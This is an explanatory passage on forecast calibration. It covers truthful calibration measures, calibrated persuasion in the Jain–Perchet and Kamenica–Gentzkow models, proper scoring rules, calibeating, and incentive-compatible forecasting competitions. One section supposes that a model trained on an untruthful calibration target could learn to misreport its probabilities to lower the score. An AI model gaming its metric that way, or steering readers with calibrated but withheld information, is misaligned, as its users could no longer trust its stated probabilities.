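On a fixed set of questions, honesty may only tie for the best expected score. The expected ATB on the 1,000 questions is 0.00017 both for the honest expert and for a forecaster who always says 30%. If the evaluator instead draws the questions at random from a large pool, the honest expert's expected ATB is still 0.00017, but the constant forecaster's rises to 0.00021 because the base rate now varies between draws. Hartline and colleagues prove that honesty is then the only best strategy. The values 0.00017 and 0.00021 are the Brier scores of forecasters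 B and A divided by 1,000, so the advantage in expected score from knowing more than the base rate is tiny in a large batch.

The proof needs the events to be independent. Suppose that a single cause makes all 1,000 events happen or all of them fail, with equal probability. Honest forecasts of 50% have an expected ATB of 0.25. A forecaster who says 25% for an arbitrarily chosen half of the questions and 75% for the other half gets a better expected score, 0.203.

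*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), by Lu, Wu, Hartline and Hu, extends the batch result to classifiers that pick one of many answers and state their confidence. It shows that applying a truthful yes-or-no measure to the stated confidence is not truthful, partly because the forecaster also chooses which answer to name. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with 100 possible answers each, and the best answer to each question has a 50% chance of being right. An honest forecaster names that answer and has an expected ATB of 0.00025. If it instead names an answer it knows is wrong, with 1% confidence, its ATB is 0.0001.

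### Why exact truthfulness is impossible in sequence

ATB is not truthful if the forecaster learns outcomes as it goes along. In the 300-day example, ATB is 0.0004 for the honest record and zero for the doctored one. In August 2026, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful when outcomes arrive one at a time, even if it only has to be truthful for independent events.

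Their warm-up argument assumes that the order of the days doesn't affect the measure. Suppose a fair coin decides whether it rains on each of the first ten days, and the next ten are certain to be wet. The honest forecasts are 50% for the first ten days and 100% for the rest. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the first ten days are all dry, and the honest record then looks badly calibrated because it never rained on a day with a 50% forecast.

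Suppose each of ten days has an independent 50% chance of rain, and the next ten days are certain to be wet. An honest expert forecasts 50% for the first ten days and 100% for the rest. A second expert does the same unless the first ten days all turn out dry, in which case it keeps forecasting 50% through the ten wet days. Its record then has ten dry days and ten wet days at 50%, which looks perfectly calibrated, while the honest record has only dry days at 50%. Over a long enough record, any complete and sound calibration measure must give the second expert a lower error in this case. The two experts make identical forecasts in every other case, so the dishonest one has the lower expected error. Under expected calibration error (ECE), its error is 0.25 lower in that one case, or about 0.00024 lower on average.

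The full proof drops the assumption about order and compares two ways of producing a record. In the first, the forecaster says 50% every day and a fair coin decides the weather, so the record is calibrated. In the second, the forecaster says 50% on dry days and 100% on wet days, so rain never follows a 50% forecast. A complete and sound measure must eventually give records produced the second way a higher expected error.

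Gokul and colleagues then change one kind of record into the other, one day at a time. The expected error is higher at the end than at the start, so it must rise at some step. That step changes only the forecast on one wet day, from 50% to 100%. So for at least one history of the earlier days, forecasting 50% on a day that is certain to be wet gives a lower expected error than forecasting 100%. Finally, they construct independent weather in which that history can occur. An expert who lies only after that history has a lower expected error than an honest one.

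The proof also gives a minimum for the gain from misreporting. If Δ is the difference in expected error between the two kinds of record over T days, the most that some expert can gain is at least

$$\frac{2^{\,2-T}}{T}\,\Delta .$$

For 100 days this is about 3 × 10⁻³² times Δ. Repeating the argument with an event less likely than heads on a fair coin gives a minimum that shrinks more slowly, though still exponentially in the number of days. The theorem gives only a minimum, so the gain under measures in use may be larger.

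Exact truthfulness remains impossible even under weaker requirements. Suppose the measure only has to distinguish honest constant forecasts from wrong ones, as in the 2024 paper, but has to be truthful for all weather, including when days depend on one another. If the chance of rain is 75% every day, a forecaster who always says 50% then has an expected error at most three times that of an honest one. If the honest forecaster's error vanishes over time, the other's does too, so the measure is not sound. Two manuscripts by Pahan Dewasurendra, which Gokul and colleagues describe as independent of their own work, prove similar impossibility results under slightly different definitions.

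### An almost truthful measure

Exact truthfulness fails only because of very rare histories, so a measure can come extremely close. Gokul and colleagues start from the smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for bad luck, and count anything below zero as zero. They then add a small multiple of the Brier score:

$$\max\bigl(\text{smooth calibration error}-T^{-\alpha},\,0\bigr)+T^{-\alpha}\times\text{Brier score},$$

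where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1/2. An honest expert almost never exceeds the allowance, so it has almost nothing to gain by balancing its record, while the squared-error term makes misreporting costly. For long enough records, the honest expert's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable by a factor of at most 1 + exp(−T^(1−2α)/64). With α = 1/4 and a million forecasts, the excess in this formula is less than one part in a million.

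With α = 1/4, the allowance for 300 days is 0.24. Both experts in the example fall well below it, so only the Brier term is left. The measure is 0.0200 for the honest expert and 0.0224 for the other, so the honest expert does better.

But over 300 days, a forecaster who is 20 percentage points too high every day also falls below the allowance, so only the Brier term penalizes the error. On a record of ordinary length, the measure is mostly a scaled-down Brier score. The allowance falls to 0.10 at 10,000 forecasts and 0.03 at a million. A smaller α strengthens the guarantee of truthfulness but makes the allowance larger.

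### How much the incentive matters

In the 300-day example, misreporting lowers the expert's expected ECE by 0.013. This gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of days, so it falls to 0.0013 over 30,000 days. An evaluator checking only whether a forecaster is badly calibrated can usually ignore a gain this small. The gain matters more when the evaluator ranks forecasters by ECE, because an honest expert will tend to lose to an equally knowledgeable one who misreports to balance its record, and may lose to one who always states the base rate. If forecasts rarely repeat and the evaluator doesn't bin them, misreporting can lower ECE from 0.48 to 0.013.

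The incentive may also matter more when developers use a calibration measure as a training target. Suppose they train a forecaster to minimise its Brier score plus λ times its ECE. In the 300-day example, each dry day on which the expert says 50% adds 0.25 to the total squared error and removes 0.5 from the total calibration error, so misreporting lowers the combined score once λ is above 0.5. With λ = 1, the combined score is 0.103 for the honest record and 0.093 for the misreported one. Misreporting adds less squared error when the true chance is close to the forecast that needs correcting. Saying 50% when the chance is 45% adds only 0.0025 to the expected squared error and offsets 0.05 of a past surplus of rain, so a λ just above 0.05 can be enough.

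Hartline and colleagues write that optimising an untruthful calibration measure makes predictions less trustworthy, giving the example of a doctor who misreports a tumour risk to look better calibrated. Their argument is about incentives, and they do not report an experiment in which training had that effect, so it is a conjecture that training amplifies the small gains described here. It might, because training adjusts a model over many steps to lower its target, and pooling forecasts is a simple way to lower ECE. However, a model can balance its record only if it sees earlier outcomes, and pooling no longer lowers the target if the Brier score or another proper score has a large enough weight in it.

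## Calibrated forecasts chosen to steer a decision

A forecaster may misreport only to improve its calibration score, but many forecasters also care what readers do with the forecasts. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, give the example of a financial analyst who earns a commission when a client buys a particular asset. The analyst wants to look reliable but also wants the client to buy, and can pass a calibration check while influencing that decision.

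Suppose an event happens on 300 of 1,000 days, and a forecaster knows in advance which days those are. The reader acts whenever the forecast is 50% or more, and the forecaster gains each time the reader acts. Honest forecasts are 100% on the 300 event days and 0% on the other 700, so the reader acts on 300 days. The forecaster can instead say 50% on the 300 event days and on 300 others, and 0% on the remaining 400. The event then happens on half of the days with a 50% forecast and on none of the days with a 0% forecast, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the reader acts on 600 days.

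No perfectly calibrated forecaster can get the reader to act more often than that, because the event has to happen on at least half of the days when the reader acts, and it happens on only 300 days. More generally, if the base rate b is below the reader's threshold c, the reader can be made to act on at most a share b/c of the days. If b is at least c, the forecaster can forecast b every day and the reader will always act.

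### The prosecutor and the judge

The numbers in this example come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), an influential economics paper. A judge believes there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty. She considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but by law he must report the full result.

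The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation is conclusive. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Those innocent defendants are 30% of all defendants, so the investigation points to guilt in 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty. The judge convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

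Probability theory requires only that the judge's beliefs after the investigation average out to her belief before it. Here 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any mix of beliefs with the right average, some investigation produces it, so the prosecutor only has to choose the mix with the highest average payoff. On a graph of his payoff against the judge's belief, the payoff is 0 below 50% and 1 from there on. A straight line between two points on the graph gives the average payoff from mixing those two beliefs. At a belief of 30%, the highest such line is the one from 0% to 50%, which gives him an average payoff of 0.6.

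The judge is certain that the defendant is innocent when she acquits, but she is indifferent between the two verdicts when she convicts. If the evidence for conviction were any stronger, the prosecutor could secure more convictions by letting it implicate a few more innocent people.

The result depends on the prosecutor being unable to distort or conceal what the investigation finds. If he could, he would report evidence of guilt every time, and the judge would have no reason to listen. *bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong post by an economist, connects the model to worries about persuasive AI. It also raises the practical concern that listing all the relevant states of the world would be impossible in most cases.

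### A calibration test in place of the law

In Jain and Perchet's model, a calibration test replaces the prosecutor's legal duty. In each period the forecaster states a probability, the reader acts, and then both see the outcome. The reader doesn't know how outcomes are generated or how the forecaster chooses its probabilities. If the average gap between past forecasts and observed frequencies is within a set tolerance, the reader treats the current forecast as correct and chooses the best action for it. Otherwise the forecaster incurs a penalty for that period, such as a lost commission. The tolerance shrinks towards zero, slowly enough that an honest forecaster rarely fails the test.

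Jain and Perchet's main theorem covers outcomes whose statistics stay the same over time and show up in any sufficiently long record. If the penalty for failing the test is high enough, an informed forecaster's best long-run payoff equals the payoff from the best persuasion policy. The forecaster has made no binding promise, but if it says 50% too often, the event will follow fewer than half of those forecasts and the forecaster will fail the test. Failing occasionally could leave it with a more favourable mix of days when it passes. They prove that any gain from this is at most proportional to the number of failures, so a large enough penalty outweighs it. In the 30% example, a penalty of 3.42 times the gain from one action is enough.

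The proof relies on a description of all the forecasts that calibration allows. A calibrated forecaster can merge days with different true probabilities and announce their average, but it can't spread its forecasts further apart than the true probabilities. Jain and Perchet illustrate this with weather that stays the same from one day to the next with probability 80%. Honest forecasts of rain are 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster can mix the two kinds of day, forecast 60% and 40%, and still pass a calibration test. A forecaster that announces 100% and 0% will fail.

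A forecaster therefore needs knowledge to steer. If a reader in this climate acts whenever the forecast is 60% or more, honest forecasts lead them to act on half the days. The forecaster can instead say 60% on all the days with an 80% chance and on half of those with a 20% chance. That group has two 80% days for every 20% day, so its average is 60% and the forecast is calibrated. The reader then acts on 75% of days. A forecaster that knew the weather in advance could raise this to 83%.

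A forecaster may aim to hold users' attention rather than to steer a particular decision. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that gains reputation from precise forecasts but loses users' time, because people who get a precise answer stop looking for more information. The true daily chance that the market is up is either 5% or 95%. For some weights on reputation and user time, the platform does best by announcing 15% and 85%. It picks the forecast on the wrong side of 50% one time in nine, which keeps it perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.1275, worse than the 0.0475 for honest forecasts.

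An uninformed forecaster can pass the test too, as Foster and Vohra proved, but it has much less influence. In one of the two cases that Jain and Perchet analyse, the chance of the event depends only on the last few outcomes, in a way the forecaster doesn't know. The forecaster can guarantee roughly the payoff it would get by announcing the base rate every day. With a base rate of 30% and a threshold of 50%, that announcement never leads to action, while the informed forecaster gets action on 60% of days. With a base rate of 60%, it leads to action every day.

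The guarantee is weaker if an opponent chooses the outcomes. At a base rate of 60%, the forecaster can then guarantee action on about 20% of days, because the opponent can make the event certain on one day in five and keep its chance just under 50% on the rest. Jain and Perchet conclude that an expert can be credible without information but needs it to profit fully from strategic forecasting.

### Skill with information held back

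The table compares the steering forecaster with an honest one that has the same information and with one that knows only the base rate. A mistake means either acting on a day without the event or failing to act on a day with it.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Days the reader acts | Reader's mistakes | ECE | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100% on 300, 0% on 700 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
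| Steering | 50% on 600, 0% on 400 | 600 | 300 | 0 | 0.15 | 29% |
| Base rate | 30% on 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0.21 | 0% |

The steering forecaster's squared error is 0.25 on each of 600 days and zero on the others, so its Brier score is 0.15. This is clearly better than the score from always forecasting the base rate, and an evaluator would be right to conclude that the forecasts are informative.

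The record doesn't show that the forecaster could have done better. Someone who could rule out the event on 400 days, but couldn't tell the other 600 apart, would honestly produce the same forecasts. A second forecaster with the same information and no reason to steer would expose the withholding, because it would have a Brier score of zero on the same days. A less informed rival would not expose it. The steering forecaster also compares well with a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

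The evaluator may also have its own information. If dark clouds appear before 200 of the event days and at no other time, checking the cloudy days separately exposes the forecaster, because the event follows every 50% forecast it made on those days.

### What the reader gains or loses

Without forecasts, a reader who knows the base rate never acts and misses 300 events. With the steering forecasts, the reader catches every event but acts needlessly on 300 days. The reader makes 300 mistakes either way, and so gains nothing from the forecasts even though the forecaster knew every answer.

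The reader loses nothing either, since no other use of calibrated forecasts, including ignoring them, does better than taking them at face value. Jain and Perchet prove a long-run version of this for their game. But a reader who could recognise 200 of the event days unaided would make 300 mistakes by trusting the forecasts and only 100 by ignoring them.

The steering forecasts may benefit readers with other thresholds. Someone who minds a missed event four times as much as a needless action has a threshold of 20%. Without forecasts, they would act every day, 700 times needlessly. With the steering forecasts, they would act needlessly 300 times. A reader with a threshold of 60% never acts with or without the steering forecasts, though honest forecasts would have helped them.

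The forecaster also has to know the threshold. If it has many readers whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share who act on a forecast equals the forecast. Calibrated forecasts always average 30% here, so on average 30% of readers act, and the forecaster can't change that by grouping the days differently. Kamenica and Gentzkow likewise point out that the prosecutor may be able to influence the judge as long as her action isn't linear in her beliefs.

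Readers are less safe when the test tolerates some error. With an ECE of 0.05 allowed, the forecaster can say 50% on 700 days, including all 300 event days. The event follows 43% of those forecasts, and the reader makes 400 mistakes, 100 more than with no forecast. A forecaster that knows only the base rate can cause about as many mistakes by saying 50% on 250 days picked at random and 30% on the others. The reader then acts on a quarter of the days, and the ECE is about 0.05.

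Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, study how a forecaster can best use an allowed amount of calibration error when the forecaster's payoff doesn't depend on whether the event occurs. They find that the forecaster does best with forecasts that are overconfident where the true expected outcome is high, underconfident where it is low, and perfectly calibrated in between.

Readers who learn from experience and never check calibration can be misled in another way. In a game that Jain and Perchet construct, the forecaster uses two labels, "low" and "high", correctly for the first half of the game and then swaps them. The reader keeps choosing whatever has worked best after each label. The forecaster averages about 2.55 per period, compared with 2 for the best strategy that stays calibrated. The reader averages 5, the same as if they had ignored the forecasts, and would have averaged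 6.4 with honest ones. A calibration check would catch the swap, because the frequency of the event after "low" drifts from 20% to 50%.

### Paying for miscalibration

The penalty in Jain and Perchet's theorem is large enough to rule out deliberate miscalibration. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) lets the size of the penalty vary. In its model, an online platform makes forecasts about a product, and a customer decides whether to buy. The platform wants a sale but incurs a penalty of λ times its miscalibration, the expected distance between the probabilities it states and the true probabilities given its forecasts. The customer can't see the platform's algorithm but knows the base rate and, in equilibrium, correctly anticipates how the platform behaves.

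To apply their result to the 30% example, suppose each action adds 1 to the forecaster's payoff. If λ is zero, the forecaster will always announce whichever number is most likely to bring action, so the reader ignores the forecast. If λ is positive, saying 50% on one more day without the event adds 0.5 to the total error, for a penalty of λ/2. The forecaster will refrain only if the chance that the reader acts on a 50% forecast is at most λ/2. With λ = 1, the reader acts on half of those forecasts, which is 30% of all days. Once λ reaches 2, the reader can act on all of them, and the forecaster gets action on the full 60% of days.

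A higher penalty therefore helps the forecaster by making the forecasts more believable, but it doesn't help the reader. In the forecaster's best equilibrium, the reader is always indifferent about acting on a 50% forecast, so the reader is no better off than without forecasts, whatever the value of λ. Guo and Shmaya contrast this with models in which a sender can only announce a definite fact and is penalized for announcing a false one. In those models, a sender who wants to avoid the penalty has to reveal everything. A penalty on miscalibration doesn't have this effect, because a vague forecast can be perfectly calibrated.

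With more than two possible outcomes, a low penalty also makes the claims more extreme. In one of Guo and Shmaya's examples, a product is worth −2, −1 or 1 to the customer. When λ is at least 2, the platform claims a 50% chance of a good product in its sales message and sends that message for 75% of products. When λ is 1.25 or less, it claims a 60% chance and sends the message for 62.5% of products. Overusing the stronger claim would create a larger error, so the customer has more reason to believe it.

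These results depend on how the penalty measures distance. Under some measures, a slight exaggeration incurs almost no penalty, and the platform always exaggerates. In an example with λ = 1, it reports 82% when the true chance is 50%, and the customer knows to read 82% as 50%.

Guo and Shmaya suggest that the property website Redfin exaggerates in this way. Redfin labels a home "hot" if it estimates at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks of going on sale. Of the 2,150 hot homes they followed in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018, 53.1% had an accepted offer within two weeks. An overconfident model would produce the same gap without any sales motive, and a buyer who took the 70% at face value would be misled either way.

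## What strictly proper scoring rules add and where they stop

Vague forecasts can match the observed frequencies perfectly, so a forecaster that only has to stay calibrated can be as vague as it likes. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects a worse score if it reports anything other than its belief, including a vaguer forecast.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Suppose an event has probability p and a forecaster reports q. Its squared error is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so its expected Brier score is

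$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=q^2-2pq+p=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2 .$$

The forecaster can change (q − p)² but not p(1 − p). The squared term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best only by reporting p. The same algebra holds if p is the forecaster's belief rather than the true probability. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.25 from reporting 90%. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) rely on this proof when they score AI agents on prediction-market questions by the Brier score. They reject trading profit as a measure because it also depends on the timing and size of the agents' bets.

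The logarithmic score is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and the slope of that expression as q changes is

$$-\frac{p}{q}+\frac{1-p}{1-q}=\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)} .$$

The expected score falls as the forecast q rises toward the true chance p and rises once q passes p, so it is lowest at q = p. The Brier and log scores differ most for rare events. If the true chance is 1% and the forecaster says 0.1%, the error raises the expected Brier score by only 0.00008 but the expected log score by 0.014.

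Some natural-looking scores, such as absolute error, are not strictly proper. If a forecaster believes p and reports q, the expected absolute error is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is linear in q, so a report of 0% or 100% always minimizes it. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%.

Other scores are proper but not strictly proper, which means that a misreport can match the expected score of an honest report but never beat it. Foster and Hart point out that every decision problem produces a proper score if the forecaster's penalty is the loss of a user who follows its forecasts. For example, if that user carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 25%, a forecaster who believes 90% can say 30% and get the same score, because the user carries the umbrella either way.

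### Why balancing and pooling stop paying

A forecaster can repair its calibration error because the value of today's forecast depends on what happened on earlier days. The Brier score adds up separate daily penalties. Let pₜ be the chance of rain on day t given everything that has happened so far, qₜ the forecast and aₜ the outcome. As long as the weather doesn't react to the forecasts, then for any strategy

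$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t (q_t-a_t)^2\Bigr]=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)\Bigr]+\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t (q_t-p_t)^2\Bigr].$$

The first sum on the right is the same for every strategy, and no term of the second sum can be negative, whatever the past errors.

This is why the expert who balanced its 300-day record lowered its ECE but got a worse Brier score. Pooling unlike cases worsens the Brier score for the same reason. An expert who says 30% for questions with chances of 10% and 50% is off by 0.2 on each, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 per question to its expected Brier score. When the true chances are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, saying 50% every time instead of the true chance greatly improves the unbinned ECE but raises the expected Brier score from 0.241 to 0.25.

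Hedging without knowledge also worsens the Brier score. In a climate with an independent 30% chance of rain each day, the hedging procedure that alternated at random between 25% and 50% would score about 0.22, compared with 0.21 for someone who always says 30%. The penalty is proportional to the square of the misreport, so small misreports change the score very little.

### Calibeating

The Brier score is the sum of the calibration score and the refinement score. Foster and Hart show that anyone can remove nearly all of the calibration score from another forecaster's Brier score as the forecasts arrive. Their method, "calibeating", replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the forecaster announced the same number. The first time the forecaster announces a number, any replacement works.

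If the forecaster chooses among k different numbers, the Brier score of the replacements after t days exceeds the forecaster's refinement score by at most

$$\frac{k(\ln t+1)}{t}.$$

This excess tends to zero, so in the long run the replacements beat the original forecasts by the full original calibration score. The guarantee holds for any weather and any forecasts, even if an opponent chooses both.

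The proof rests on an identity about averages. Take the n days with one particular forecast, let x₁, …, xₙ be their outcomes, and let mᵢ be the average of the first i outcomes. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-m_{i-1})^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-m_n)^2+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1i\,(x_i-m_{i-1})^2 .$$

Each replacement is the average of the outcomes before it, so the left side is the total squared error of the replacements. The first sum on the right is the total squared error from forecasting the final average every time. The last sum is the extra error from not knowing that average in advance, and it is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is at most ln n + 1.

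Forecaster C, who said 20% and 60% for questions that resolved yes 10% and 50% of the time, had a Brier score of 0.18, of which 0.01 was its calibration score. If the 1,000 questions are independent and arrive one at a time, each answered before the next, replacing C's forecasts gives an expected Brier score of about 0.172, close to the 0.17 that C's sorting allows. The worst-case guarantee ensures an improvement on C only after about 1,700 questions. Early replacements can be poor. If the first 60% question resolves yes, the replacement for the second is 100%. Foster and Hart prove that no method can guarantee an excess over the score the sorting allows of a smaller order than (ln t)/t after t questions.

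The replacement can't add knowledge because it uses only the forecaster's grouping of the days, and would work equally well if the forecaster announced "red day" and "blue day". Applied to a constant forecaster, it produces the running frequency of rain. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, found the same limit in practice with a related correction. Using 231,521 credit card complaints, they tested forecasts of which ones ended in monetary relief. Recalibrating the forecasts of a 30-billion-parameter language model that had not been trained on the task fixed its calibration but left it worse than a logistic model. The replacement also requires forecasts to repeat, since otherwise there are no earlier days to average.

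Calibeated forecasts need not be calibrated, so someone could calibeat them in turn. Foster and Hart avoid this by running a separate calibration procedure, such as their hedging method, for each number the original forecaster uses. The resulting forecasts are calibrated and keep the original sorting. A forecaster who hedged over the whole record would lose that sorting.

The same method can calibeat several forecasters at once by grouping days by the combination of their forecasts. With many forecasters, however, there are many combinations, so each group accumulates days slowly.

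### Calibeating under other scores

Foster and Hart (2026) show that calibeating, unlike calibration, does not carry over from the Brier score to every bounded proper rule. Their counterexample has ten days, five of them rainy. One forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on five days, one of which is rainy, and 80% on the other five, four of which are rainy. A second gives 100% on two rainy days, 0% on two dry days and 50% on the remaining six, half of which are rainy. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but the first does slightly better under the spherical score, which is also bounded and proper.

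The simple replacement method still works for every proper rule whose penalties change gradually with the forecast, but it can fail when the penalties jump. Suppose the forecaster loses a point whenever its forecast is on the wrong side of 50%, with 50% itself counting as a forecast of rain. The weather alternates between dry and wet, starting dry, and the original forecaster says the same thing every day. The replacement forecast is 50% on the first day and the past frequency of rain after that. This frequency is below 50% before every wet day and exactly 50% before every later dry day, so the replacement is wrong every day. Any constant forecast would be wrong on only half the days.

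Foster and Hart's remedy is a stronger condition, complete calibeating, which requires the new forecasts to be calibrated on every group of days that share both the original forecast and the new one. This secures the gain under all bounded proper rules at once, and someone who has the new forecasts can then ignore the original ones in any decision without loss. These results don't cover the log score because its penalties have no upper limit. An event that had never happened would get a forecast of 0%, and the penalty would be infinite the first time it did happen. Foster and Hart's version for the log score avoids this by starting every group with a small positive count.

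Foster and Hart conclude that evaluators should test experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone. A forecaster can achieve calibration by keeping track of past forecasts and outcomes, but a low refinement score requires some ability to tell on which days the event is more likely.

### Why a good score does not certify a forecaster

If p is the true probability of each event, the lowest expected Brier score anyone can reach is the average of p(1 − p), and the lowest expected log score is the average of −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), called the entropy. Both depend on how unpredictable the events are. Foster and Vohra consider a test that passes a forecaster whose log score matches the entropy, but object that the evaluator would have to know the entropy in advance. They conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate a single forecaster when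 the true probabilities are unknown.

Suppose a forecaster says 30% on every question and has a Brier score of 0.21. If each event had an independent 30% chance, no one could have done better on average. If half the events had a 10% chance and half had a 50% chance, the best possible average score was 0.17. If someone could have known every answer, the best possible score was zero. The forecaster's score is 0.21 in all three cases, so it doesn't show how much better they could have done. An evaluator may know the best possible average score for dice or for a simulation they wrote, but not for elections or wars.

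An evaluator might try to take the floor from the forecaster's own numbers. A forecaster who says q implies an expected squared error of q(1 − q), and the evaluator could compare that with the actual error. But with outcome a,

$$(q-a)^2-q(1-q)=(a-q)(1-2q),$$

so the comparison only measures whether outcomes exceed forecasts on average, with more weight on forecasts far from 50%. It is another calibration check, and the constant 30% forecaster passes it.

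Even when forecasters answer the same questions, the mix of questions affects their ranking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly and says 50% for each coin toss has a Brier score of 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the coin tosses, has a Brier score of about 0.1 and looks clearly better. If the second forecaster's coin-toss forecasts were calibrated at 18% and 82%, the log scores would be 0.347 and 0.338, so the gap would nearly close.

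What a good proper score shows also depends on what the forecasts are scored against. Sudjianto and Burakov study smaller "student" models trained on the probabilities of a larger "teacher" model instead of on outcomes. They note that a good proper score against those probabilities shows that the student reproduces the teacher, not that the teacher is right. On the credit card complaints, a student trained on a logistic teacher's probabilities had the same decision costs as the teacher, while a student trained on actual outcomes had costs 8% lower.

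### How many questions a comparison needs

Since proper scores are suited to comparisons, an evaluator has to know when a difference in scores is more than luck. If forecaster A says 30% on every question, and forecaster B correctly says 10% on half of them and 50% on the others, their expected Brier scores differ by 0.04, but the difference varies widely from question to question.

| True chance | A's score minus B's if the event happens | If it doesn't | Average | Variance |
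|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.32 | +0.08 | 0.04 | 0.0144 |
| 50% | +0.24 | −0.16 | 0.04 | 0.0400 |

The average variance is 0.0272, so the standard deviation is 0.165. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.165/√n. The gap of 0.04 equals two standard errors when n is (2 × 0.165/0.04)², or about 70. With that many questions, A would have the better score only about 2% of the time, but the measured gap would fall short of two standard errors half the time. The evaluator needs about 140 questions for an 80% chance of measuring a gap of at least two standard errors.

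The number of questions needed to tell two forecasters apart rises quickly as their forecasts get closer. If one forecaster gives the true probability p on every question and the other is always off by δ, the expected gap in their Brier scores is δ² per question. The standard deviation of that gap is 2δ√v, where v is the average of p(1 − p), so the expected gap reaches two standard errors after 16v/δ² questions.

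| Correct forecasts | Constant forecast | Brier gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 30% | 0.04 | 68 |
| 20% and 40% | 30% | 0.01 | 320 |
| 25% and 35% | 30% | 0.0025 | about 1,330 |
| 29% and 31% | 30% | 0.0001 | about 33,600 |

In this table, the number of questions needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the gap in scores. It grows faster when both forecasters are wrong, because they may disagree a lot while scoring almost equally well. Suppose one says 20% and the other 40% for events with a 27.5% chance. The first is better by 0.01, but showing this takes about 1,280 questions, four times as many as the same gap requires in the table. If the disagreement stays the same size, halving the gap in scores quadruples the number of questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov find the same growth when they compare an AI agent with the market price. Detecting an advantage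 of 0.02 with 80% probability takes about 350 questions, and detecting one of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many.

These figures assume that both forecasters answer the same questions. If A and B answered separate sets drawn from the same pool, each would need about 170 questions instead of 70, because luck in the draw of questions would no longer cancel out. The figures also assume that events are independent. If questions came in groups of ten that always resolved the same way, the comparison would need 68 groups, or 680 questions, instead of 68 questions.

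### When the forecaster wants something other than a good score

The proofs of propriety assume that the forecaster wants the best expected score, but in a competition it wants to finish first. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters predicting a single event, with a prize for the better score. The first believes the chance is 80%, and the second says 90%. If the first reports 80%, it wins only when the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If it reports 95%, it wins whenever the event happens, which it thinks has an 80% chance. The exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0225, but the prize depends only on the ranking.

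Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler in which forecasters who care about rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. They also describe a real case from the machine-learning competition host Kaggle, which runs an annual contest to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

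Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition can strictly reward honesty if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. With one event and the rivals' forecasts fixed, a report can lead to only four results: the forecaster always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. There are infinitely many possible reports, so some must lead to the same result, and a forecaster who believes one of them loses nothing by reporting another.

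Their solution is a lottery whose odds depend on the scores. With two forecasters and one event, each starts with a 50% chance of the prize. The forecaster with the better Brier score gains half the difference between their scores, and the other loses the same amount. In the example, the honest forecaster's chance of winning is 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't, which averages 50.5% by its own beliefs. Reporting 95% instead would lower that average to 49.4%. The rival's score affects the odds but gives the first forecaster no reason to misreport.

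Under mild technical conditions, no other competition that keeps two forecasters honest about a single event picks the more accurate one more often. But a 50.5% chance of picking correctly is barely better than a coin toss. For many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The more accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize slowly approaches certainty as the number of events grows. If the true chance is 80% every time, it takes some 40,000 events for that forecaster to have about a 98% chance of winning. Comparing total Brier scores would take only about 256 events to pick the right forecaster as reliably, if both forecasters stayed honest.

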